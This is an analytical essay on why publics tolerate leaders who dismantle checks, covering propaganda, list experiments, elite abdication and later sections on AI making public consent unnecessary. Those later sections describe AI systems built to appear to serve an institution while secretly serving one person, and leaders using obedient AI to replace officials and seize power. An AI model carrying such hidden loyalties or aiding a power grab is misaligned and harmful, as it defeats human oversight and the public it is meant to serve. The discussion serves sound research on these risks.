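Events can also weaken informational autocrats. A worker who has lost his job knows it, whatever the television news reports, although Russian officials have had some success in blaming foreigners for economic trouble. Some rulers fall back on force, as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey did when it detained tens of thousands of people after the failed coup of 2016.

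### Radio, rallies and an open internet

Guriev and Treisman's theory assumes that the media can change what people think of their rulers. German state radio opposed the Nazis until they took it over in 1933, so researchers can compare its effects before and after the takeover. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse reception. Reception depended partly on terrain and distance from a transmitter, which had little to do with local politics.

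Between 1930 and early 1933, access to radio significantly reduced the Nazi vote. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, and a national election followed on 5 March. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that one month of Nazi control had wiped out radio's entire earlier effect. Nazi terror was spreading at the same time, but it would explain this result only if it was worse where reception was better.

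Radio then helped the party recruit members and, once the dictatorship was secure, incited people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and had the opposite effect in places with little of it. Propaganda seems to have worked mainly by encouraging people to act on prejudices they already had.

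Hitler's campaign speeches won him fewer votes than their reputation suggests. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) compared changes in the Nazi vote in areas where Hitler spoke with changes in similar areas where he did not, across five national elections before the dictatorship. According to IFLScience, a science news site, they found a notable effect only in the presidential runoff of 1932, when his speeches gained him one or two percentage points in the areas he visited. That campaign lasted only a month, and his opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Selb and Munzert concluded that economic and political conditions helped Hitler far more than his charisma as a speaker.

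Their method can detect only a speech's local effect. If newspapers spread Hitler's words across the country, voters everywhere may have responded, and the comparison would miss that. Still, these were some of the most famous political speeches in history, and most of them barely changed the local vote. Germans could still read newspapers that opposed Hitler and hear other parties, so they probably learned little new from another rally. The radio takeover removed a source of opposing information, which is much closer to what Guriev and Treisman have in mind.

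Giving people access to censored information may have less effect than taking it away. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and involved 1,400 students, according to the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news.

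Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to visit foreign news sites. The figures here come from a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. For four months, students could earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, these students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than those who had received only access. By the end, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep the connection.

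Reading foreign news for a few minutes a week made the students more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving the country. Across all the outcomes that Chen and Yang measured, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 56th. When a student learned of a sensitive event from foreign news, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly, but Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to spread the news through the student population, given how few students had read it in the first place. They concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people gained access to an open internet.

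This complicates the idea of an informed elite, because students at a Beijing university are about as likely as anyone to belong to it, yet most did not look for the news when they could. They kept reading after the payments ended, which suggests they had not known what they were missing. As Yang told the American Economic Association, censorship depends on the demand for information as well as the supply. But students are unusual, and a worried factory worker might have searched harder or been too frightened to search at all.

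### Ten people in a square

People who know what is wrong with their ruler may still keep quiet if everyone around them does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this behavior in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. If ten people in a square have thresholds for protesting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 starts shouting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten are protesting.

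| Thresholds | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |

In the second row, one person is slightly more cautious, and the protest stops after one man shouts. In the third, everyone is slightly more cautious, and nobody protests. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

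Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In his model, people choosing what to say in public weigh the benefit of being on the larger side, which can offer more company and protection, against the discomfort of pretending to hold a view they do not. They ignore their effect on the outcome because one voice hardly changes it. This makes silence even easier to sustain than in Weingast's game, where each group's resistance can be decisive.

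Such a calculation can produce the thresholds in the square. Suppose each of the ten people gains one point for every other person who makes the same choice, whether loyalty or protest. When k others are protesting, a person gains (9 − k) − k = 9 − 2k more points from loyalty than from protest. People protest when d, their discomfort at pretending to support the regime, is at least that large. Someone with d = 9 will protest alone, someone with d = 7 needs one companion, someone with d = 5 needs two, and so on down to d = −9. A negative d means that the person privately likes the regime and would be pretending by joining the protest.

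These ten people have thresholds of 0 to 9, and all ten end up protesting, even though five of them like the regime. Now suppose the police get better at identifying protesters, which makes protesting 2 points riskier. Every threshold rises by one, so nobody protests, although no one's opinion of the regime has changed. An observer who judged opposition by the number of protesters would overestimate it in the first case and miss it entirely in the second.

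Kuran's most striking example is Iran. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly predicting from exile that the monarchy would fall, but he told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. The Shah fled in January 1979. In Russia, Tsarina Alexandra dismissed the unrest of February 1917 as "a hooligan movement" two days before the monarchy fell.

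The model also explains why misery so often fails to produce revolt. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between levels of discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turned his theory into a computer simulation and, after refining some of its assumptions, reproduced the pattern of rare but sweeping collapses.

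However, the theory is much better at explaining revolutions than at predicting them. Under the theory, a regime's fall shows that people had been hiding their hatred of it, but people may also be hiding their hatred of a regime that survives. Iranians may have hidden their hatred of the Shah before 1978, or they may have turned against him that year as his troops shot demonstrators. Only a measure of private opinion taken beforehand could have shown which was true.

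### Measuring what people hide

Researchers try to do that with list experiments. They might show half of a sample the names of three politicians, and the other half the same three names plus Putin's. If people in the first group support 1.2 of the names on average and people in the second support 2.0, about 80 percent of people support Putin.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) found roughly that in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, which reports the experiments Svolik cites. They used two national surveys, in January and March 2015. Frye put the share of people who misreported their views at 6 to 7 percent in the first experiment and 8 to 9 percent in the second, according to Columbia SIPA, his university's school of international affairs.

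Even that small gap may not reflect fear. The researchers also measured support for Fidel Castro in the same way, and Russians had little reason to lie about him. Asked directly, 60 percent said they supported him, but the list experiment put his support nine points lower, the team reported in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. List experiments may therefore understate support for anyone, perhaps because people lose count or skim. If the error was as large for Putin, hardly anyone was hiding opposition to him in early 2015.

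The team repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 and reported the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* This time Putin appeared 10 to 20 points less popular than in ordinary polls, but tests on less sensitive figures again suggested that the lists were understating support. The researchers called the findings ambiguous. Russia had become more repressive since 2015, so more people may well have been hiding their views, but these experiments cannot show how many.

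Chinese respondents appear to hide more. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90 percent supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only between 50 and 70 percent did in list experiments. They attribute the difference to fear of repression, and treat the lower figures as an upper limit on real support because some people may be too frightened to answer honestly even in a list experiment.

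The Russian results suggest an error in the other direction, so "upper limit" is probably too confident. If list experiments understate support in China by nine points, as they did for Castro in Russia, true support could be from about 60 to 80 percent. That would still leave a gap of more than ten points for fear to explain. Other Chinese list experiments have produced broadly similar figures. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several, with estimates ranging from 62 percent for trust in national leaders to 77 percent for support of the central government.

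*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) tests for fear in another way, by measuring how much more often people decline to answer questions about the regime than political questions that are not sensitive. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents were no more likely to give politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was involved in the survey. This is some evidence against the view that fear explains most of the party's support, although people may assume that the party sees their answers whoever runs the survey.

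List experiments are also imprecise, because differences in people's opinions of the other names add noise to the result. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error can easily be nine points either way, as large as the whole discount for Putin. A person who supports everyone on the list, or no one, still reveals their view of the leader. Lists also measure how many people support a leader but not how strongly. *Why We Should Be Confident That Putin Is Genuinely Popular in Russia* concedes that the 80 percent who support him might stick with him through anything or desert him at the first provocation.

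More importantly, a list experiment can detect whether people are hiding their opinions, but not whether they have been deceived. A Russian who sincerely admires Putin because state television hides his failures will count him among the politicians she supports, and the researchers will record her support as real. The 80 percent figure is therefore evidence against the idea that most Russians secretly opposed Putin in 2015, but it is also what Guriev and Treisman would expect. Both mechanisms seem to operate in China. Many people there hide their opinions, and Chen and Yang's students show that some of the sincere support depends on what people have not read.

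### If AI makes control cheaper

Suppose AI lowers the cost of censorship, propaganda and monitoring. If rulers depend mainly on manufactured belief, they could silence more critics without cutting living standards to pay for it, so informational autocracy could spread to richer and better-educated countries than Guriev and Treisman expect. People there would sincerely approve of the leader, list experiments would give similar results to ordinary polls, and the main danger to the leader would be an economic slump too deep to explain away. If rulers depend mainly on manufactured silence, monitoring would raise everyone's threshold for protesting, or let the police find and remove the one person who would protest alone. Protests would become rarer even as private discontent grew, and the results of list experiments would diverge further from those of ordinary polls. Such a regime could still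 collapse quickly if the monitoring failed or the people who ran it changed sides. A leader who used AI for both purposes would be harder to remove than one who relied on either alone, because he could persuade most people and monitor the rest. How far chatbots can persuade people, and whether people come to accept Chinese-style surveillance, are separate empirical questions.

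## The view that elites decide and the public follows

Public opinion matters a great deal in all the explanations so far of why people tolerate a leader who dismantles checks. Larry Bartels thinks it matters much less. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (Bartels, 2023), he argues that Europe's democracies are in trouble because leaders exploited or mismanaged old weaknesses, while public opinion changed little.

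### Stable opinion, eroding democracy

If public opinion had caused the erosion, it should have changed first. A working paper with the same title (Bartels, 2020) tests this with the European Social Survey, which interviewed almost 350,000 people in 23 countries between 2002 and 2019. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for immigration rose from 5.3 to 5.7. Support for further European integration rose from 5.3 in 2004–05 to 5.5 in 2018–19. Trust in politicians and satisfaction with democracy barely moved. German support for immigration stayed at 6.2 even after hundreds of thousands of refugees arrived in 2015.

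Populist parties gained votes slowly. According to a count Bartels cites, their average vote share in 32 Western democracies rose from 9.9 percent in the 1990s to 12.4 percent in the 2010s. They also did not do best where people held the most populist views. Of the eight European countries with the strongest right-wing populist sentiment in 2014–17, only Hungary and France had a right-wing populist party with at least 10 percent of the vote. Such parties flourished in Switzerland, Denmark and Norway, where that sentiment was among the weakest. Bartels concludes that their success depends more on skilled leaders and helpful electoral rules than on public demand.

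Hungary and Poland are the hard cases for this view, because democracy did erode there. In 2006 a recording leaked in which Hungary's Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, admitted to party colleagues that the government had lied "in the morning" and "in the evening". At the next election, in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53.1 percent of the vote. The electoral system turned this into just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. After declaring that voters had carried out a "voting booth revolution", Fidesz deputies wrote a new constitution, though the party had not campaigned for one.

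In a 2009 survey, conservative ideology was by far the best predictor of feeling close to Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party. Dissatisfaction with democracy and hostility to immigrants or the European Union had little or no effect. Hostility to immigrants and the EU began to predict support for the party only in 2015, after Orbán had been in power for five years, which suggests that many of his supporters learned these views from him.

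Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election with 37.6 percent of the vote, after secret recordings had embarrassed the governing party. It had promised child benefits and tax breaks under the slogan "Good Change" and kept its combative leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, in the background. Within two months of winning, it began remodeling the constitutional court. Bartels calls what happened in both countries "illiberalism by surprise".

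He thinks voters then put up with it because life got better. Between 2009 and 2019, Hungarians' average satisfaction with the economy rose by three points on a ten-point scale. Their trust in parliament and politicians nearly doubled, and they even became more satisfied with how democracy worked.

This is good evidence about how backsliding began, but weaker evidence about why it continued. Hungarians did not choose an illiberal government in 2010, but by the 2014 election they had lived under one for four years. Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 44.5 percent that year, and the party won again with the help of biased media and election rules it had rewritten. Those media may also have produced some of the later satisfaction, as Guriev and Treisman would expect.

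Bartels also doubts that polarization was to blame, because Hungarians in 2009 were spread across the left-right scale about as widely as the French or the Swedes. But people can place themselves fairly close together on that scale and still loathe the other party, which would be enough to stop them from voting for it.

### Publics that stood by

Nancy Bermeo had earlier reached a similar conclusion about much worse breakdowns. She notes in *Getting Mad or Going Mad?* that 26 of Europe's 28 states were parliamentary democracies in 1920, and that 13 of those 26 had become dictatorships by 1938. Her *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003) covers twenty cases: the interwar collapses, the South American democracies that fell to the right after the Cuban Revolution, and three democracies that survived serious crises.

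Bermeo found that most people's loyalties were surprisingly stable in hard times, although many scholars had assumed that voters desert the centre for the extremes. In the vast majority of cases, voters did not choose dictatorship at the ballot box. The apparent polarization came mainly from politicians who changed sides, newly enfranchised voters and people whom parties had mobilized for the first time. Politicians moved apart and then mistook the actions of a small group for what most people wanted.

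On this account, Germany, where the Nazis became the largest party in free elections, was the exception, and Italy was more typical. In October 1922, King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign a decree of martial law that would have let the army stop the Fascists' march on Rome. Soon afterward he made their leader, Benito Mussolini, prime minister, although the Fascists held only 35 of the 535 seats in the lower house.

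Bermeo still holds the public partly responsible. People generally did not mobilize for the dictators, but they acquiesced by not promptly mobilizing for democracy. Her evidence counts against the idea that people demanded dictatorship, but it cannot show whether more resistance would have prevented it.

### How parliaments give themselves up

If elites decide, it is puzzling that so many of them choose to surrender their power. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff studied two parliaments that voted away their own powers, Germany's in March 1933 and France's in July 1940.

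On 21 March 1933, Adolf Hitler's government submitted a bill that would let it, for four years, make laws and even change the constitution without parliament. The bill needed two-thirds of the votes. Two days later, 444 deputies voted for it and 94 against. The opponents were all Social Democrats, since the Communists were in jail or in hiding. Hitler's coalition held 340 seats, which gave it about 63 percent of the 538 votes cast, so the bill would have failed if every deputy from the smaller parties had voted no. The largest of those parties, the Catholic Centre Party, voted yes.

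In *Abdication and political collapse*, an essay for Politika, Ermakoff examines three usual explanations for the Centre's vote in favor of the bill and presents evidence against each. The first is fear. Nazi activists had been attacking opponents for weeks, and on the day of the vote a crowd outside the building threatened trouble if the bill failed. But the Social Democrats, who were in greater danger than the Centre's deputies, still voted no. The second is that the deputies misjudged Hitler. But in early March their chairman, Ludwig Kaas, had told an audience in Cologne that the party would never tolerate a one-party monopoly, and a confidential party memo warned of the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. The third is that they secretly agreed with the Nazis. But on the morning of the vote, Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, told them the bill was "the most monstrous thing"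 ever asked of a parliament, and another deputy called the decision one of the hardest of his life.

Ermakoff argues that most deputies did not know what to do and wanted above all to do the same as their colleagues. Kaas told them that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized." A few deputies, including Joseph Wirth, another former chancellor, spoke against the bill in that meeting, while the others waited for a signal.

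Suppose that 10 of a party's 70 deputies are certain to vote for a bill, 15 are certain to vote against it, and the other 45 will join whichever side they expect to be larger. The party votes 55 to 15 for the bill if those 45 expect most of their colleagues to support it, and 60 to 10 against it if they expect most to oppose it. The party can therefore approve the bill by a wide margin even though more of its committed deputies oppose it than support it. Deputies may judge what the others will do by watching colleagues commit themselves publicly one after another, as in Granovetter's crowd. When nobody does, they guess from private conversations or from some event that everyone has witnessed.

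The French parliament met in Vichy in July 1940, less than three weeks after the armistice with Germany. Pierre Laval, the deputy prime minister, proposed giving Marshal Philippe Pétain, the hero of the First World War, full powers to write a new constitution. On 9 July the deputies voted 395 to 3, and the senators 229 to 1, in favour of revising the constitution. The next day, the two houses met together and gave Pétain full powers by 569 votes to 80.

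Many members would have looked to Édouard Herriot, the president of the lower house and a veteran republican, for a signal on whether to resist. On 9 July he signalled that they should go along by asking the deputies not to disturb the unity that had formed around Pétain, and on the 10th he abstained.

Fear probably played a larger part than Ermakoff allows. The Socialist leader Léon Blum, who voted no, later said he had watched colleagues change within two days out of fear of fascist gangs in the streets, the French army nearby and the Germans beyond it. Threats did not stop the Social Democrats from voting no in 1933, but they may have swayed the Centre, partly by making it more dangerous to vote no alone. Ermakoff's theory is also better at explaining why a group acts together than at predicting which way it will go. Still, it explains how a parliament can approve something that many of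 its members dread. The Centre's vote also supports Bartels's point about voters, because people who had backed the party on 5 March, after hearing its leaders denounce Nazi rule, saw it vote for Hitler's Enabling Act 18 days later.

### What leaders expect voters to tolerate

Svolik responds that leaders consider how voters will react before they act. He argues that politicians like Orbán understand that most of their supporters would rather tolerate abuses than elect the other side. If so, the public can influence events without saying anything.

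Suppose two presidents each expect 53 percent of the vote in a two-candidate race, and both would like to take over the courts. The first thinks he would lose 5 points by doing so and end up with 48 percent, so he leaves the courts alone. The second thinks he would lose 2 points and still win with 51 percent, so he takes them over. Nobody protests in the first country, because nothing has happened, and few people protest in the second, because they do not mind enough. An observer who looked only for changes in opinion would conclude that the public had no influence, although public tolerance determined what each president did.

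The stable opinion in Bartels's surveys is therefore compatible with Svolik's view. A public's tolerance may stay the same for decades and start to matter only when a leader wins a two-thirds majority. In *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*, Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues (2023) describe far-right voters and nonvoters as a "reservoir of tolerance" on which ambitious politicians can draw. They found no group in seven countries that rewarded candidates for undemocratic positions. Bartels accepts part of this, and said in his interview with Grossmann that anti-democratic feeling among a party's supporters might tempt its leaders to act.

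Leaders behave as if voters might object. Kaczyński would have had little reason to stay in the background in 2015 if he had thought voters didn't care. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, argues that politicians approach a power grab in small steps and claim to be saving democracy because they fear a backlash. In her experiments, Americans saw the preparatory steps as much less threatening than the power grab itself, and less threatening still when politicians justified them as good for democracy. Bor and Mazepus found that such justifications had little effect, so the small steps may matter more than the justifications.

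However, the backlash that leaders fear may never come. *The populist phantom* (Bartels, 2025) notes that Republican members of Congress who had supported or condoned Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election did about as well in the 2022 general elections as those who had not, and were much less likely to lose a primary. The general election results suggest that the public hardly restrained them. Their party's own voters even seem to have pushed them to support or condone the attempt, judging by the primaries, and that is hard to describe as the public merely following.

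### Three times power was checked

Most of this evidence comes from democracies that failed or eroded. But in Poland, South Korea and Hungary, leaders who overreached were stopped, and the order of events shows what elites and the public each did.

In Poland, voters acted before elites did. Hundreds of thousands of people joined opposition marches in Warsaw in June and October 2023, and on 15 October about 74 percent of the electorate voted, the highest turnout since the end of communism. The governing Law and Justice party came first with 35 percent, but three opposition alliances together won a majority of seats. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, gave its prime minister the first chance to form a government, which delayed the change by several weeks. On 11 December the new parliament rejected that government and elected Donald Tusk prime minister. Election officials had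 counted the votes properly, and Law and Justice left office.

Bartels credits elites here too. He points out that Law and Justice's vote share was only slightly below the 38 percent that had brought it to power in 2015, and says the real change was the opposition leaders' determination to govern together. But the party had won almost 44 percent in 2019, so it lost about eight points in four years. The opposition had run as three main alliances in 2019 too, and cooperation after the election would have been useless without the extra seats. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023), the result confirmed Bartels's claim that Poles did not want what Kaczyński had built. That seems right, but it also means that voters removed him when they had a usable alternative.

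In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and the army banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked citizens to come. Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, promised to stop the decree. Thousands of people gathered outside while police blocked the gates and legislators climbed the fences. Special forces landed by helicopter and broke in through windows, but staff delayed them with furniture and fire extinguishers. Around 1 a.m. the 190 legislators who had got inside, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon agreed to lift martial law before dawn, within six hours of declaring it.

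The legislators' vote was decisive because the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. The soldiers' restraint was just as important. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag the legislators out, and they did not do it. Prominent people in both parties committed themselves in public almost at once, so others knew what to expect, which is the reverse of the process Ermakoff describes. The crowd made it harder for the troops to act quickly without bloodshed, and many Koreans remembered the army's massacre of protesters in Gwangju in 1980.

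Public opinion mattered more in the days that followed. On 7 December most of Yoon's party boycotted a vote to impeach him, and the vote failed. Huge protests took place over the next week, and polls found that about three-quarters of Koreans wanted him impeached. On 14 December enough members of his party changed sides for a second vote to pass. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025.

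Hungary's change of government began with a split inside the elite. In February 2024, Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. She resigned, and Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider who had been married to the former justice minister, publicly broke with the party. Tens of thousands of people came to his rallies. His party, Tisza, won about 30 percent of the vote in the European election that June, and several smaller opposition parties later stood aside for it. On 12 April 2026, with record turnout, voters gave Tisza a two-thirds majority in parliament. Orbán conceded that night.

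The most likely explanations for Orbán's defeat are ordinary. The economy had stagnated for several years, inflation had passed 25 percent in early 2023, and the EU was withholding billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law. Magyar talked mostly about corruption, hospitals and the cost of living. This fits Bartels's argument well, because the prosperity that had kept Orbán in office was gone. It also fits Svolik's, since disappointed Fidesz voters could support Magyar, a conservative former insider, without giving up much. The electoral system also magnified Tisza's victory, as it had Orbán's earlier ones.

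But Hungary is hard to explain if elites alone decide. Orbán had a disciplined party, friendly media and rules written for his benefit, and voters still removed him after 16 years. They needed a credible challenger and officials who would count the votes, but those would not have been enough if most Hungarians had stayed loyal or stayed at home. In all three countries, politicians gave people something definite to support, and the public's response then made it harder for other politicians to hold out. The elite view is more convincing when decisions take hours or days, as in Vichy and Seoul, than when a leader must keep winning elections.

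### If the power rests on AI

No one has tested this view on AI, but it implies that a few people's conduct would matter more than public opinion. The officials who run a government's AI systems could refuse an unlawful order or report it, engineers could refuse to build a secret means of control, and a company's board could dismiss an executive who tried to use its models to seize power. If Ermakoff is right, most of them would wait to see what their colleagues did, so early public refusals by respected people would strongly influence the rest. Refusal would be harder if only a few insiders understood the system, because outsiders could not signal their opposition or gather in protest. On Svolik's account, all of these people would also be guessing what the public would tolerate. The prediction assumes that leaders still need them, which may not be true if AI can replace officials and soldiers.

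## The view that AI makes public consent unnecessary

When President Yoon declared martial law in Seoul, he needed soldiers to remove the legislators, and the soldiers did not do it. Some researchers think a future ruler could use machines instead, and would then need the public's consent much less. Their main claim is a forecast, and the evidence for it comes mostly from the past.

### The people a ruler needs

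Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, because one person cannot guard a palace, collect taxes and run a power station. Soldiers can refuse to leave their barracks, officials can lose files on purpose, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income. A ruler therefore has to win people over or frighten them, and frightening them takes more people. If AI systems can do the work, a refusal harms the ruler much less, and he has less reason to offer anything in return for cooperation.

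In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of Ghana. The military took power there in a coup, but handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. The soldiers could not make the country function alone, and they belonged to the society that was turning against them.

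The same dependence may explain why rulers granted political rights at all, according to a literature review in *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026). Leaders found it easier to raise mass armies when they also extended the vote, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers wanted a say in return. Industrial employers needed educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to the people who had to pay for it.

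Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed revolt was the main cause, because countries where many civilians own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger of revolution. The British prime minister Earl Grey also reportedly said that his electoral reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Under either explanation, AI would weaken the pressure on rulers to share power, because a ruler with an automated army needs no recruits and has less to fear from a crowd.

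### Institutions that stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the public can lose its influence without anyone plotting against it. People keep institutions on their side partly through explicit means, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly implicitly, because institutions that cannot work without people have to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

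For more than a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI replaces most of that labour, households lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. The government then gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so it gains less from educating its citizens. It can also automate much of its police and army, and use AI to draft and apply laws that officials and judges now interpret with some discretion. Each step has a respectable justification, either that the AI is cheaper or better or that a rival state is already using it. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits lobbying for more automation.

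The result could be comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, and citizens can no longer follow or influence what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure even basic needs and freedoms. Most publics would probably go along with relative disempowerment, because they would have little to protest about until they had lost the means to protest effectively.

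The nearest existing cases are countries that live on oil. Kulveit and colleagues point out that their governments depend less on taxes from citizens and can use the oil money to keep elites and the military loyal. Yet Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, probably because it already had strong parties, courts and elections when it found the oil. This suggests that losing economic importance does less harm to people who already have legal power and are used to exercising it. The comparison is limited, though, because oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, judges or election officials, as AI might.

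### Leaders who need fewer helpers

Some people might also use AI to take power deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for a research group that studies advanced AI, considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. It names three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
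- Developers could build systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve one person or a small group.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.

Each factor can make the others worse. For example, the head of a company who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could have them build hidden loyalties into the next generation without any employee knowing.

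According to Forethought, AI could help an elected leader remove checks on his power even if the army stays human. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use fully because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use all of them and enforce the law mainly against opponents. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse or report an order, which would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. Meanwhile, job losses and other upheaval caused by AI could make the public easier to win over.

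In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. The media protest and officials resign, but the courts let him proceed. This is executive aggrandizement as Bermeo describes it, except that AI systems can replace the officials who resign. Mass resignations would normally leave a leader short of staff.

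Davidson told AXRP that leaders who grab power today need a plausible cause to hold their supporters together, which limits how brazen they can be. He suggested Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of an elected leader removing checks on their power. Eight months later, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán in an election that he still needed people to run. Davidson's argument implies that a leader with enough loyal AI would not depend on people in this way.

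Big projects have also needed big workforces, and someone had to persuade those workers to accept the project. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, because most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Hadshar thinks elections might continue but become too slow to have much influence if AI transforms society within a few years. Once machines do all economic and military work, she writes, strikes and uprisings "won't have any bite". Hadshar also co-wrote the Forethought report, so her profile does not independently support it.

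Forethought said in April 2025 that all three risk factors depended on AI far more capable than existed then. Governments and armies would also have to make wide use of obedient or secretly loyal systems. AI has improved much since then, but no government can yet replace its soldiers or police with machines.

### When repression costs less than concessions

A small model shows how automation could change a ruler's choice. Suppose the public demands concessions, such as fair elections or higher pensions, that would cost the ruler C. If he refuses, he must spend F on security forces, and he loses the output of people who stop work. The economy produces Y, people do a share h of the work, and strikes stop a share s of what people do. The ruler represses the public if

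F + shY < C

Suppose an economy's output is 100 and concessions would cost the ruler 20. Repression would cost him 5 for security forces, plus the output lost to strikes, which stop a quarter of human work. If people do 80 percent of the work, strikes reduce output by 20 and repression costs 25 in total, so the ruler concedes. If people do only 8 percent, strikes reduce output by 2 and repression costs 7, so he represses. He switches from concessions to repression when the human share of the work falls below 60 percent.

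This assumes the security forces always obey. If human soldiers have a 10 percent chance of refusing, and the ruler would then lose everything (a loss of 100), repression adds another 10 to his expected loss.

| | People do 80% of the work | People do 8% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | Costs 35, so he concedes | Costs 17, so he represses |
| Machines that always obey | Costs 25, so he concedes | Costs 7, so he represses |

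In this example, a ruler with human soldiers keeps making concessions until people do less than 20 percent of the work. Human soldiers therefore protect workers long after most workers have lost their economic importance.

The cost of repression is also the most the public can get by threatening to refuse. It falls from 35 to 7 as the ruler automates the economy and the army. He may never have to use force, because he can offer concessions worth 6, and people who know how little they can get by refusing may accept. An observer would see a government making concessions and a quiet public, even though the public had lost four-fifths of its bargaining power.

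*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its model concentrates on the risk that a revolt succeeds, and leaves out the output lost to strikes because only a small part of the workforce gets the chance to revolt. Each potential rebel has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is, and the revolt succeeds only if enough others join. If a rebel gives up a wage w, and nothing else, for a reward b that comes only with success, the regime survives with probability w/b. The reward is proportional to the income of the owners of capital, since a successful revolt would seize that income.

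Suppose workers earn 10 each, the owners' income is 20 per worker, and the reward equals that income. The regime survives with probability 10/20, so the owners can expect to keep 10 per worker. Now suppose automation lowers wages to 8 and raises the owners' income to 32. The regime survives with probability 8/32, and the owners can expect to keep only 8. A government that acted for the owners and could control only the pace of automation would therefore choose the pace that maximized total wages. In a loose ancient precedent, the emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because he wanted to go on feeding the poor.

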